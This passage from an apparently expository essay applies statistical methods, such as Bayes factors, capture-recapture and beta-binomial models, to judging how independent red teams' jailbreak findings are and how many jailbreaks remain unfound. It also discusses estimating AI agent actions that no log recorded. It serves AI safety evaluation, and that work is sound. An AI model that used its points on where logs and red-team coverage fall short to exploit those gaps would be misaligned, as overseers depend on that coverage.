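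The comparison with random guessing is weak because it assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen. Many questions include an option that looks right to anyone who makes a common mistake, and two unrelated models could both choose it. Part of the excess agreement may therefore come from the questions.

### When difficulty enters the baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of this excess agreement survives when the baseline allows for difficulty. ("Monoculture" is their term for models agreeing more than they should.) They used slightly different sets of models from the same two leaderboards, 72 from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. Their baseline was an item response model, which psychologists developed for exams. Written for red teams, it is

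P(team j succeeds on attack i) = Φ(aᵢ sⱼ + dᵢ)

where sⱼ is the team's skill, dᵢ is how easy the attack is, aᵢ is how much skill matters for that attack, and Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability. Given these quantities, the model assumes that results are independent. Jo and colleagues fitted it to the leaderboard answers, subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results, and measured the correlation between what was left over for each pair of models.

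When they gave every item the same difficulty, the leftover correlations were strongly positive, slightly more so than with earlier methods. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank greatly, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the fitted difficulties could also reflect how tempting each wrong answer was. This pattern looks like the one in the invented example, where clear dependence disappears once we separate the easy attacks from the hard ones.

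A second experiment weakens that reading. Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests (which combine many decision trees), 15 were small neural networks and 2 were logistic regressions. The random forests should make similar mistakes because they work in the same way. But Jo and colleagues found that the leftover correlations were little more than noise when they fitted the item response model to the forests alone. They saw correlations among the forests emerge only as they added the other models, and then 25 artificial models whose results were independent by construction.

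This happens because the item response model's difficulty ratings are estimated from the results. If 40 similar models all fail on the same person, that person is rated a hard case. But the rating reflects difficulty for random forests, so subtracting it removes the similarity the analysis was meant to detect. The OpenAI models on HELM showed the same pattern. They appeared uncorrelated when analysed alone and correlated when the data included other companies' models.

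Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't tell which explanation is right for HELM as a whole. The models may be independent given difficulty, or they may be so similar that their shared mistakes make questions look hard. An analyst with results from five red teams that all use the same attack software would face the same problem. If the analyst estimated each attack's difficulty from those teams' own results, the teams could look independent because the software's limits would be mistaken for difficulty.

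### Why some hidden factor always works

Jo and colleagues state an extreme form of this problem as a theorem. For any joint pattern of successes and failures among any number of teams, however strongly dependent, there is a hidden factor such that the teams' results are independent given its value and the overall pattern exactly matches the original.

We can carry out the proof on the invented table. The hidden factor is a label on each attack, with four possible values and these probabilities: "both succeed" (12%), "only A succeeds" (8%), "only B succeeds" (8%) and "neither succeeds" (72%). Once we know an attack's label, each team's success rate on it is either 0 or 1. Learning one team's result then can't change the probability of the other's, so the two results are independent. Averaging over the labels gives back the original table. With five teams, the same construction needs at most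 2⁵ = 32 labels.

The theorem resembles de Finetti's, but it doesn't need the teams to be exchangeable, and the hidden factor can be far more complex than a single success rate. These labels explain nothing because they only restate the results, and they would work equally well if B had copied all of A's attacks. The hypothesis that the teams are independent given *something* therefore fits every possible data set, so no data can count against it.

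A Bayes factor needs a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, so a hypothesis of conditional independence has to name the variable it conditions on. The invented data are strong evidence against independence given each team's success rate, but they moderately favour independence given whether the organisers rated the attack easy or hard beforehand. A report that gives only "a Bayes factor for dependence" omits which variable the independence hypothesis conditioned on.

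A range of models lies between the overall success rate and the four useless labels, each allowing more kinds of hidden factor than the last. Jo and colleagues found that the leftover correlations approached zero as they gave the item response model more dimensions of ability. An analyst can always make the dependence disappear by adding enough factors, so she needs some other basis for deciding which factors to allow.

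### Which kinds of difficulty to allow for

Jo and colleagues recommend basing this decision on theory about how the results arise, and on what variation the baseline should account for. Their own analysis shows that this takes considerable judgement. When they gave the Hugging Face models two dimensions of ability, the models fell into two clusters, which matched who had built the models and from what better than they matched subjects such as mathematics and reading comprehension. A split by subject might fairly have been treated as an ordinary difference in skill, but Jo and colleagues decided that a shared origin was part of what they were trying to measure. They therefore kept the simpler baseline and concluded that these models do agree too much.

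Similarly, some jailbreak attacks are hard for all attackers, while others are hard only for people who use certain methods. Suppose neither invented team has a Welsh speaker, and 10 of the attacks work only when written in fluent Welsh. Both teams fail on all 10. Judging by their results, these attacks are hard, and after subtracting that difficulty, the shared failures no longer count as evidence of dependence. But a Welsh speaker would find the attacks easy. This kind of dependence matters if the second team was hired to cover what the first one misses.

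The right baseline depends on the question. To investigate whether B had seen A's list of successes, it makes sense to allow for every other reason the teams might agree, including their similar training and tools. Any remaining agreement is better evidence of copying. To judge how well the two teams together represent the attackers a model will face, an analyst should allow only for difficulty that those attackers would share, and count any further agreement as dependence between the teams.

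*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows how different the two answers can be. In the study, 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. After subtracting the average error for each question, the remaining errors of teammates were nearly independent, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But the average errors themselves had a correlation of about 0.65 between different models, on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Adding more teammates would average out the independent errors but not the shared ones. The shared errors could come from similar training text, the questions or mistakes in the answer key, although an audit suggested that the answer key was not the main source.

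Conditional independence was almost perfect in that study, but this was little reassurance because the factor the analysis controlled for was itself a shared error. The invented split might have the same flaw. If whoever sorted the 100 attacks had the same background as the two teams, the "easy" label may partly reflect what is easy for people with that background.

Inaccurate ratings cause the opposite problem, making independent teams look dependent. Suppose the invented teams really are independent given true difficulty, but the organisers put 6 of the 24 easy attacks in the hard group and 6 hard ones in the easy group. If the teams were independent within each mislabelled group, we would expect them to share about 8 successes in total, given their success rates there. They would actually be expected to share about 12, and the extra overlap would come entirely from the sorting mistakes.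 Results from an earlier model would also be an imperfect guide to difficulty, since Chang and colleagues found that many reliable jailbreak prompts stop being reliable on a model from a different pretraining run.

Results from other teams can help show whether a split captures general difficulty or difficulty specific to teams like A and B. Suppose eight more teams, each with different methods from A, B and one another, try the same 100 attacks. If they succeed on about 70% of the "easy" attacks and 4% of the "hard" ones, the difficulty is probably general, and the figure of 21 to 1 for conditional independence is the right one for judging whether A and B share something unusual. If they succeed on 20% of both groups, the "easy" attacks were easy only for teams like A and B. The split then reflects what A and B have in common, so an analyst who wants to know whether they have the same blind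 spots shouldn't use it to explain away their agreement.

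## When teams search freely and unfound failures are invisible

Every Bayes factor so far has used d, the number of attacks on which both teams failed. In the free-search version of the invented example, a = 12, b = 8 and c = 8 are unchanged, but d is now the number of working jailbreaks that neither team found, which nobody can count directly.

Biologists have the same problem when they count animals, and they solve it with a method called capture-recapture. To estimate how many frogs live in a pond, they catch some, mark them, release them and later catch more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the frogs. A 2015 column published by USENIX, an association for computing researchers, applied this method to computer security. With red teams, the failures in A's report are the marked frogs, and the failures in B's report are the second catch.

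### Estimating the missing number from two lists

If the teams are independent, the odds that B found a jailbreak are the same whether or not A found it. Those odds are a to b for the jailbreaks A found and c to d for the ones A missed. Setting a/b equal to c/d gives

d = b × c / a = 8 × 8 / 12 = 5.3

Adding the 28 distinct findings gives the same total as before, 20 × 20 / 12 = 33.3. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

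The two-list formula in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26 to 41 for the total. The teams have already found 28, so at most about 13 would remain. But this interval accounts only for chance and assumes independence, which is usually false according to *Smooth Post-Stratification in Multiple Capture-Recapture* (Kurtz, 2012).

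If the teams aren't independent, we can rearrange the formula for the odds ratio, ad/(bc), to get

d = odds ratio × b × c / a

An odds ratio of 1 gives 5 unfound jailbreaks, an odds ratio of 3 gives 16, and an odds ratio of 13.5 gives 72. Even an odds ratio of 3 puts the total at 44, outside the interval.

The odds ratio of 13.5 comes from the shared test set, where many of the 72 attacks that failed for both teams may have been duds. In free search, d counts only jailbreaks that work, so an analyst should remove the duds from a shared test set before calculating an odds ratio for this formula.

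### Why two lists can't test independence

The independence model for free search has three unknowns (the total number of working jailbreaks and the share that each of the two teams finds), and the data are also three numbers. A total of 33.3 and a rate of 60% for each team fit the invented counts exactly. If the teams had shared only 2 findings and had 18 each to themselves, a total of 200 and a rate of 10% would fit exactly too. Whenever the lists overlap, some total makes independence fit perfectly.

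In the shared test set, the total was fixed, so a large overlap could be surprising under independence. Here the total is unknown, and a large overlap is consistent with independence if the total is small enough. Collecting more findings doesn't help, since 12,000 shared findings and 8,000 found only by each team would fit independence just as well.

An analyst can still calculate a Bayes factor from two teams' lists, but the result depends on how many jailbreaks she assumes exist. For the same two lists, the flat-prior formula gives a BF10 of 0.57 if she assumes 33, which slightly favours independence. It gives 2.4 if she assumes 44 and 8,467 if she assumes 100.

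Putting a prior on the total doesn't remove the problem. Suppose she thinks the total is either 33 or 100. If she considers them equally likely, BF10 is 0.60. If she gives 33 a probability of only 1%, BF10 is 2.9, and at 0.1% it is 24. Independent teams would almost never share 12 of 20 findings from a population of 100, so independence is plausible only to the extent that she thought a small population possible. The prior on the strength of the dependence matters too, because it determines how likely this overlap would be in a large population.

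Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, treat this as a missing-data problem. Any estimate of the total needs an identifying assumption, which links the cases on the lists to the cases on none of them. For two lists, the usual assumption is that the lists are independent. They show that models with different identifying assumptions can fit the observed lists identically and still give arbitrarily different totals.

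### Which way the estimate goes wrong

Two lists aren't enough to estimate the odds ratio, but knowing how the teams worked may show whether it is above or below 1. If it is above 1, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is too low.

Shared methods have this effect because they lead both teams to search the same places. Differences in difficulty between jailbreaks have the same effect, even if the teams have never met. Suppose 100 working jailbreaks exist, and each team independently has an 80% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 80 hard ones. On average, each team finds 20 and they share 13, so the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31, instead of 100. About 73 jailbreaks remain unfound, nearly all of them hard. The estimate also leaves out any jailbreaks that neither team had a chance of finding, such as ones that need fluent Welsh.

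Passing findings from one team to another also lowers the estimate. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, describe the medical version, in which someone who seeks medical care may be more likely to seek social services, so the two services' lists overlap more than independent lists would. Suppose red teams A and B each independently find 20 of 100 jailbreaks, with 4 in common, which gives the correct estimate of 100. If A then passes B ten findings that B had missed, B's list grows to 30 and the overlap to 14. The estimate drops to 43, although the teams have still found the same 36 jailbreaks between them.

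Assigning teams to separate areas has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. Sun and colleagues point out that clinics serving separate districts have few patients in common, however small the population is. Suppose an organiser tells one red team to look for jailbreaks that get help with chemistry and another to look for ones that get help with hacking. Each team reports 20 findings and they share 2, so the estimated total is 200. If only 40 jailbreaks exist, 2 remain unfound, but the estimate implies that 162 do. If the teams share no findings, the formula divides by zero. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) warns that when lists don't overlap, an estimate may not exist, or several estimates may fit the data equally well.

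A bounty that pays only for the first report of each jailbreak can have the same effect. In the running example, suppose B sees that 9 of its 12 shared findings are already public and doesn't file them. B's list shrinks to 11 findings, 3 of them shared with A. The teams still hold 28 distinct jailbreaks, but the estimated number of unfound jailbreaks rises from 5 to 45.

False findings can raise the estimate, as missed matches between reports do. When Chang and colleagues checked their automated judge by hand, about 58% to 60% of the responses it had labeled jailbreaks were correctly labeled, depending on where the prompts came from. In a second check, the figure for one set of prompts was 48%. If 4 of each invented team's 8 unshared findings were false alarms, removing them would lower the estimated number of unfound failures from 5 to 4 × 4 / 12, or about 1. If both teams reported the same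 false alarms, the overlap would be too large and the estimate could be too low.

Several of these problems may affect the same exercise. For example, if two contractors share an attack tool but work on different subjects, nobody can tell even the direction of the error.

### Adding a third team

A third list lets us detect some kinds of dependence. Suppose team C also searches freely and reports 22 jailbreaks, of which 14 are among the 28 that A and B found between them and 8 are new.

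| Invented findings | On C's list | Not on C's list |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both found it | 6 | 6 |
| Only A of the two | 4 | 4 |
| Only B of the two | 4 | 4 |
| Neither A nor B | 8 | unknown |

The two-list estimate was that A and B had missed 5 jailbreaks, but C alone found 8 that both had missed. Ignoring chance, the odds ratio between A and B must therefore be at least 12 × 8 / (8 × 8) = 1.5.

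Sun and colleagues found a more striking case in a study of people who inject drugs in Brussels. Its three lists came from drug treatment centres, a crisis centre with a shelter, and fieldwork in which participants recruited people they knew. Together the lists held 306 different people. The fieldwork and crisis-centre lists alone gave an estimated total of 272, fewer than the number already counted. Sun and colleagues took this as a sign of strong positive dependence between those two lists.

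Team C's list also gives a complete two-by-two table for A and B, because it includes 8 jailbreaks that both missed. The odds ratio in that table is 6 × 8 / (4 × 4) = 3. The flat-prior formula gives a Bayes factor of 1.4, so 22 findings are far too few to decide whether A and B depend on each other. But this Bayes factor requires no assumption about the total number of jailbreaks, because it covers only those that C found.

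### Log-linear models

In 1972 the statistician Stephen Fienberg set out a general way to analyse several overlapping lists with log-linear models. These models write the logarithm of the expected count in each cell, m, as a sum of terms. For three teams,

log m = u + u_A + u_B + u_C + u_AB + u_AC + u_BC + u_ABC

where we include a term only if every team in its subscript found the jailbreak. For a jailbreak that only A found, log m is u + u_A. For one that nobody found, it is just u, so the whole problem is to estimate u. The term u_AB is the logarithm of the odds ratio between A and B among jailbreaks that C missed. Among jailbreaks that C found, the logarithm is u_AB + u_ABC. The three-way term u_ABC therefore measures how much the association between A and B differs inside and outside C's list.

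There are eight terms and only seven observed counts. If we drop the three-way term, the remaining seven terms fit the seven counts exactly. For the invented teams, dropping it means that the odds ratio of 3 for failures on C's list also applies to failures off it. The number of failures nobody found, d, must then satisfy 6 × d / (4 × 4) = 3, so d is 8.

We can drop more terms and test whether the simpler model still fits. Full independence keeps only u, u_A, u_B and u_C, so it has four terms for seven counts and can fail to fit them. In the invented example, it estimates about 5 unfound jailbreaks and predicts that only C would find about 6 jailbreaks, compared with the actual 8. The other counts are no further off than that, so a standard test wouldn't reject independence. The example has a built-in odds ratio of 3 between A and B, but 36 distinct findings are too few to show it.

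The three-way term can't be tested, however many findings there are. If the odds ratio between A and B were 9 among jailbreaks that C missed, 24 would remain unfound instead of 8, and the seven observed counts would be the same. This could easily happen if C works only in English while A and B both use the same short phrasebook for attacks in other languages. We then couldn't use C's list to measure how strongly A and B agree in those languages. Fienberg acknowledged this limitation, writing "We have no way of checking this assumption" in a passage that Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues quote.

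Estimating the unfound share is harder still when jailbreaks vary in difficulty. An analyst might assume that jailbreaks are either easy or hard and that the teams are independent within each group, as in the earlier test-set example. In free search, nobody has sorted the unfound jailbreaks, so she has to infer the groups from the overlaps between the teams' lists. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that the lists can determine the unfound share in such a model only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups, so two levels of difficulty require at least four teams. Some researchers fit models with more groups than this allows, but Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues found in simulations that the estimates are then not guaranteed to be accurate.

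### Averaging over models

With three or more lists, the analyst must choose which pairs of teams to treat as dependent, and the estimate may depend heavily on this choice. In the Brussels study, eight log-linear models of the same three lists gave estimates from 370 to 880 people. Two models that fitted about equally well by a standard criterion gave 688 and 880.

Madigan and York (1997), in *Bayesian Methods for Estimation of the Size of a Closed Population*, proposed averaging over the possible patterns of dependence instead of choosing one. The analyst gives each pattern a prior probability, updates it according to how well the pattern predicts the observed lists, and then averages the patterns' estimates of the total, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose that, for the three invented teams, full independence has a posterior probability of 60% and dependence between A and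 B alone has 40%. The two patterns give estimates of 5 and 8 unfound jailbreaks, so the weighted average is about 6. The posterior distribution also becomes wider, because it includes the uncertainty about which pattern is right. The free package *DGA*, available on CRAN, does this calculation.

King and Brooks, in *On the Bayesian Analysis of Population Size*, write that averaging over models easily overcomes the sensitivity to the choice of model. This is true only of the models included in the average. If they all leave out the three-way term, so does the average, and a narrow posterior distribution may only mean that all the models made the same untestable assumption. The Bayes factors that set the weights can't test that assumption, because they measure how well each model predicts the lists, and the unfound jailbreaks aren't on any list.

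Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how much this can matter with data on civilian deaths in the 1999 Kosovo war. Four lists together contained 4,400 people. When the researchers assumed that the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists were independent, they estimated 9,691 deaths, with a 95% interval from 8,074 to 11,308. When they dropped the highest-order term for all four lists, as an earlier analysis had done, they estimated 16,941, with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579. They prefer the independence assumption because they could defend it from what they knew of the interviews. Both organisations had covered similar areas, and neither had tried to include or exclude witnesses who had spoken to someone else.

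*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption* concludes that nobody should publish an estimate from a data set without being able to justify an identifying assumption for it. Whitehead, in *Discussion of The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption*, agrees that no estimate is possible without an assumption that the data can't test. Manrique-Vallier (2023), in *Discussion on "The central role of the identifying assumption"*, objects that the proposal rests on a misunderstanding of how capture-recapture works in practice and isn't a step in the right direction.

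The stricter view seems right for red teams. The Kosovo researchers could read about how each organisation had chosen its witnesses, whereas red teams seldom publish how they chose where to look. Red teams also miss jailbreaks that rely on techniques nobody has thought of yet, a problem with no equivalent in interview lists.

### Bounds instead of a single number

Sun and colleagues offer a compromise for analysts who can't defend an exact assumption about dependence but can rule out extreme dependence. If the odds ratio between two lists lies between a lower and an upper limit, the number unfound lies between those limits multiplied by bc/a. For the two invented teams, an odds ratio between 1 and 3 gives 5 to 16 unfound jailbreaks, and one between 1 and 10 gives 5 to 53. These ranges leave out sampling error, so a proper interval would be wider.

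In Brussels, Sun and colleagues thought all three pairs of lists were positively dependent, partly because the fieldwork had started from a few people selected by treatment centres or needle exchanges. When they allowed each odds ratio to range from 1 to 3, their 95% interval for the total was 429 to 561 people. With an upper limit of 5 it was 434 to 784, and with an upper limit of 10 it was 436 to 1,310. The lower end hardly changed, but the upper end depended almost entirely on how much dependence they allowed.

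Much weaker dependence has a similar effect on the Kosovo estimate. Assuming an odds ratio of about 1.4 between the two organisations' lists, instead of 1, raises the estimate from 9,691 deaths to 12,942. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues considered positive dependence plausible because Human Rights Watch had picked some regions based on earlier reports of abuses.

Bounds suit red-team reports better than a single estimate because they make disagreement about the teams' dependence explicit. A reader who thinks the odds ratio between two contractors' findings could be 10 can see what that implies. If the teams certainly share methods, the lower bound is also a fair minimum for the number of unfound failures, apart from chance variation.

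### A test with a known answer

Capture-recapture estimates are hard to check because people use them when nobody knows the true total. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, built a test in which the total was known. The test estimated how many actions AI agents had taken, such as changing a record or sending a message. A separate program counted every action, and the estimator did not use that count.

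Two telemetry logs recorded the actions as they happened, one kept by the programs that sent them and the other by the systems that received them. Each log passed through its own relay, a program that forwards records. A third record, the end state, showed the agents' environment afterwards, so it missed anything an agent had later overwritten or undone. In the main experiment, Theodoro shut down both relays at the same moment and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so both telemetry logs lost the same stretch of activity. On average, about 7% of the actions in a run appeared in none of the three records.

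The estimator merged the two telemetry logs into one list and compared that list with the end state, using the Lincoln-Petersen formula. This method allows the telemetry logs to depend on each other in any way, but assumes that the end state is independent of them. For the invented red teams, it would merge A and B, compare the merged list with C, and estimate 14 × 8 / 14 = 8 unfound jailbreaks.

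The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs that Theodoro kept. The other 23 of the 300 planned runs failed checks set in advance, mostly because of timing problems on the laptop that ran them. Counting all 23 as misses gives 269 of 300, about 90%. Allowing for chance, that isn't enough to show that the method meets Theodoro's 90% target. This lower figure is probably too pessimistic, because 20 of the 23 runs had complete records and the interval contained the true count in 19 of those.

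Without the end state, the range estimated from the two telemetry logs contained the true count in only 10 of the same 277 runs. The estimates were about 54 actions too low on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. The logs agreed closely because they had lost the same records, and the formula gives a low estimate of missing records when logs agree.

Theodoro also deleted records from complete logs in ways that broke the method's assumptions. The intervals should have contained the true value about 95% of the time.

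| Simulated problem | How often the interval contained the truth |
|---|---|
| Records lost one by one, matched exactly | 95% |
| Records matched by what the action did, in two environments | 89% and 40% |
| Some actions went through a tool whose individual steps no log listed | 76% |
| Logs lost records in blocks of 12 actions | 56% |
| Logs lost 20% more of the actions that the end state couldn't show | 19% |

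In the worst case the intervals were barely wider than when everything worked, so nothing in the output showed that they were wrong. In the simulations, a wider interval fixed the problem with blocks, and the main experiment used one. Theodoro concludes that deciding whether to trust such an estimate requires reviewing how the logs work, since the estimate itself doesn't show when it is wrong.

### How far this applies to jailbreaks

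The failures apply to red teams more readily than the success does. Two teams that use the same prompt library are much like two logs whose relays go down together, and their agreement would create the same false confidence. Matching jailbreaks by technique or weakness resembles matching records by what an action did, which was enough to ruin the estimates in one of Theodoro's environments.

The success depended on the end state being nearly independent of the telemetry, which Theodoro could check afterwards against the true count. Across the 277 runs, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both telemetry logs had lost and 60.4% of the others. There is no particular reason why an outage would hit actions that an agent will later undo. But with jailbreaks, difficulty affects every source. Reports from ordinary users or from monitoring a deployed model would be a different kind of evidence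 from a red team's report, but users are also more likely to stumble on an easy jailbreak than on one that takes a specialist two days.

About 93% of the agents' actions appeared in at least one record, so the estimator had to fill in only the remaining 7% or so. But nobody knows what share of a model's jailbreaks red teams have found. If it is small, a modest error in the assumed odds ratio becomes a large error in the estimated total.

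In Theodoro's data, an interval that allowed odds ratios from 1 to 1.5 contained the truth in 271 of the 277 runs and was about a quarter wider than the main estimator's. However, Theodoro chose those limits after seeing the results. The same limits would be hard to defend for red teams without evidence about how the teams' findings overlap. One way to get that evidence is to plant failures, which means the organisers hide a known number of jailbreaks for the teams to find.

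Related work is at an early stage. Theodoro cites a 2026 project that used capture-recapture to estimate how complete a language model's security audit was, treating each audit method as a separate list. Another project used several AI judges as lists to count labelling errors. Its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a raw count.

### Estimates from a single team

If only one team has tested a model, there is no second list to check for overlap, but the team's repeated findings still provide some information. When nearly every success is a jailbreak the team has seen before, continuing the same search will probably turn up few new ones.

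The Good-Turing method, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the probability that a team's next success will be a new jailbreak. It divides the number of jailbreaks the team has hit exactly once by its total number of successes. Suppose a team has 40 successes covering 20 distinct jailbreaks, of which it hit 10 once and 5 twice. The chance that its next success is new is about 10/40, or 25%. Anne Chao's formula estimates how many jailbreaks remain unfound. It divides the square of the number hit once by double the number hit twice, which here gives 10² / (2 × 5) = 10.

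Chao's formula is best read as a lower bound. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear once and two twice. Good-Turing puts the chance of a new meaning at 20%, close to the true 21%. Chao's formula gives about 2 unseen meanings, but there are actually 21, each with a 1% chance of appearing. They also warn that with so few observations, small accidents of sampling can change either estimate a lot.

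These methods assume that successes are independent random draws from a fixed distribution. A team that reports each jailbreak only once breaks this assumption, since every finding then appears once and Good-Turing gives a 100% chance that the next will be new. The analyst therefore needs a log of all successes, including repeats. Even then, the estimate applies only to the same team continuing to search in the same way. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the findings. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided motion-sensor data into 14, then 44, then 78 activity categories, and the share of the data in categories with too few examples rose each time.

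Eriksson distinguishes how much a team could discover from how much it will discover in a given amount of further searching. The second is easier to predict, but the classical method works well only when the further effort is no more than about what the team has already spent. Even past effort can be uncertain. For the HackerOne bounty, Sharma and colleagues had to estimate the total hours afterwards, from the periods in which participants had sent queries and from a survey in which they may have overstated their time.

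Clustered findings are a further difficulty. Eriksson imagines that all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition discovers either all of them or none, and counting outside the cave would not reveal how many are inside. A new jailbreak technique could be similar if a team that has never thought of it has no findings that depend on it, while the first person to think of it has hundreds.

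## Several teams and the worth of their clean reports

More than two teams often share a test set. Comparing them in pairs is awkward, because five teams, for example, make ten pairs, and each team's results appear in four of them. It's simpler to count how many teams succeeded on each attack.

In another invented example, five teams each try the same 100 attacks once, and each succeeds on 20. The table's last column comes from a model in which the teams' results on the same attack are correlated.

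| Teams that succeeded | Attacks (invented) | Expected if independent | Expected with a correlation of 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 32.8 | 58.6 |
| 1 | 12 | 41.0 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 20.5 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.03 | 4.7 |

If the five teams were independent, about 33 attacks would fail for all five teams and almost none would work for all five. In the invented results, 60 failed for all five and 4 worked for all five.

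### Binomial and beta-binomial counts

Suppose k teams are independent and share a success rate p. The number of teams that succeed on an attack, y, then follows a binomial distribution:

P(y) = C(k, y) pʸ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʸ

To allow for dependence, we can give each attack its own success rate, q, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). The teams are independent once we know q. Averaging over the possible values of q gives the beta-binomial distribution:

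P(y) = C(k, y) B(α + y, β + k − y) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function, which most statistical software can evaluate. The two parameters are α = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ, where μ is the average success rate and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two teams' results on the same attack. The correlation ρ equals the variance of q divided by μ(1 − μ), so it rescales the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. At ρ = 0 every attack has the same success rate, and at ρ = 1 each attack works for every team or for none.

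We can estimate ρ by hand from the variance of the counts, which is kμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] in this model. The invented counts have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.2, whereas independence would give a variance of 5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8. The ratio is 2.75, so 1 + 4ρ = 2.75 and ρ is about 0.44. With that ρ, another team's chance of success on an attack rises from 20% to 55% if we learn that one team succeeded, and falls to 11% if we learn that it failed.

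Both models assume that the teams are equally skilled. If they weren't, the counts from independent teams would have slightly less variance than the binomial, so unequal skill can't explain the extra variance here.

The model describes attacks of varying difficulty, but a Pólya urn, in which one team's success on an attack makes the next team's success more likely, produces exactly the same distribution. We therefore can't tell from these six counts whether the teams' findings are dependent because attacks vary in difficulty or because teams share methods.

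### The Bayes factor for five teams

With a flat prior on the success rate, the likelihood of the invented data under independence is

P(data | independence) = ∫ p¹⁰⁰ (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ dp

because there were 100 successes and 400 failures. Under dependence, with flat priors on both μ and ρ, it is

P(data | dependence) = ∫∫ ∏ᵢ [B(α + yᵢ, β + 5 − yᵢ) / B(α, β)] dμ dρ

where yᵢ is the number of teams that succeeded on attack i. (The C(k, y) terms are the same under both hypotheses and cancel.) The double integral has no simple formula, but a computer can evaluate the product on a fine grid of values of μ and ρ and take the average. The resulting BF10 is about 1.6 × 10²¹. The 95% posterior interval for ρ is roughly 0.33 to 0.57.

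Independence corresponds to ρ = 0, which is at the edge of the range the model allows. A posterior interval for ρ will therefore lie above zero even when the teams are independent, so it can't be used to test for independence. *To Vary or Not To Vary* (Vieira, Zhao and Mulder, 2025) describes how the usual approximations behind likelihood ratio tests also fail at such a boundary. The Bayes factor avoids this problem if we compute both likelihoods directly, as above. Another solution is to let ρ be slightly negative. The software package *BFpack* (2019) allows this when testing intraclass correlations, because it models the correlations directly, without a separate effect for each attack.

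The prior on ρ matters most when the teams look independent. Suppose the counts for 0 to 5 successes had been 33, 41, 20, 5, 1 and 0, almost exactly what independence predicts. The table compares four priors on ρ, each paired with a flat prior on the average success rate.

| Prior on ρ | BF10 for the correlated counts | Odds for independence from the independent-looking counts |
|---|---|---|
| Flat from 0 to 1 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 18 to 1 |
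| Favours small values, with density 4(1 − ρ)³ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 5 to 1 |
| From Bowyer and colleagues' model | 2.3 × 10²¹ | over 10,000 to 1 |
| From Longjohn and colleagues' model | about 10¹⁴ | 1 to 1 |

The last two priors come from published models for evaluating AI systems. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) considers test questions that come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. Each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The model fits red teams if we treat each attack as a cluster and each team's result as one question. Its prior gives ρ only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being below 0.1, so when the data point to a value near zero, the dependence hypothesis has predicted them very badly and the Bayes factor very strongly favors independence.

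*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives α and β priors with a mean of 10,000 each, to allow a wide range of values. Even so, these priors give ρ only about a 4 in 10 million chance of being above 0.1. The dependence hypothesis then makes almost the same predictions as independence, so counts that look independent can't favour either hypothesis.

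Both priors can be reasonable for estimating success rates, but neither group designed its prior for testing dependence. So an analyst who borrows one for a Bayes factor should first work out what it implies about ρ.

When Bowyer and colleagues compared methods on simulated data, only their clustered model gave intervals that contained the true success rate about as often as they should at every sample size. This is partly because they simulated the data from the same model, although in further tests with mismatched priors the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones. To fit the model, they draw thousands of parameter values from the prior and weight each by the probability it gives the data. The average weight is the likelihood under dependence, so computing the Bayes factor takes only one more division.

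Vieira and colleagues avoid choosing a prior on the spread of the attack effects by estimating the spread from the data. They then use the Savage-Dickey ratio to test whether all the effects are zero. This is fast and works for complicated models, but it uses the same data to set the prior and to run the test. They also found that the most probable value of the spread can be zero, which would make the method favour dependence without limit, so they use the posterior mean instead.

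### How many independent teams five teams are worth

A Bayes factor of 10²¹ leaves little doubt that the five teams' results are associated, but it doesn't measure how much their association costs. Suppose we average the results of k teams on one attack. If each result has variance σ², the average has variance

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. With n independent teams, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of teams:

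n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The five invented teams count as about 1.8 independent teams (5 / 2.75). Their 500 results estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 182 independent results would, so a 95% interval for that rate runs from roughly 14% to 26% instead of 16% to 24%.

As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, about 2.3 here. Twenty such teams would count as only 2.1 independent teams. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise found that sources of any kind with correlated errors are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

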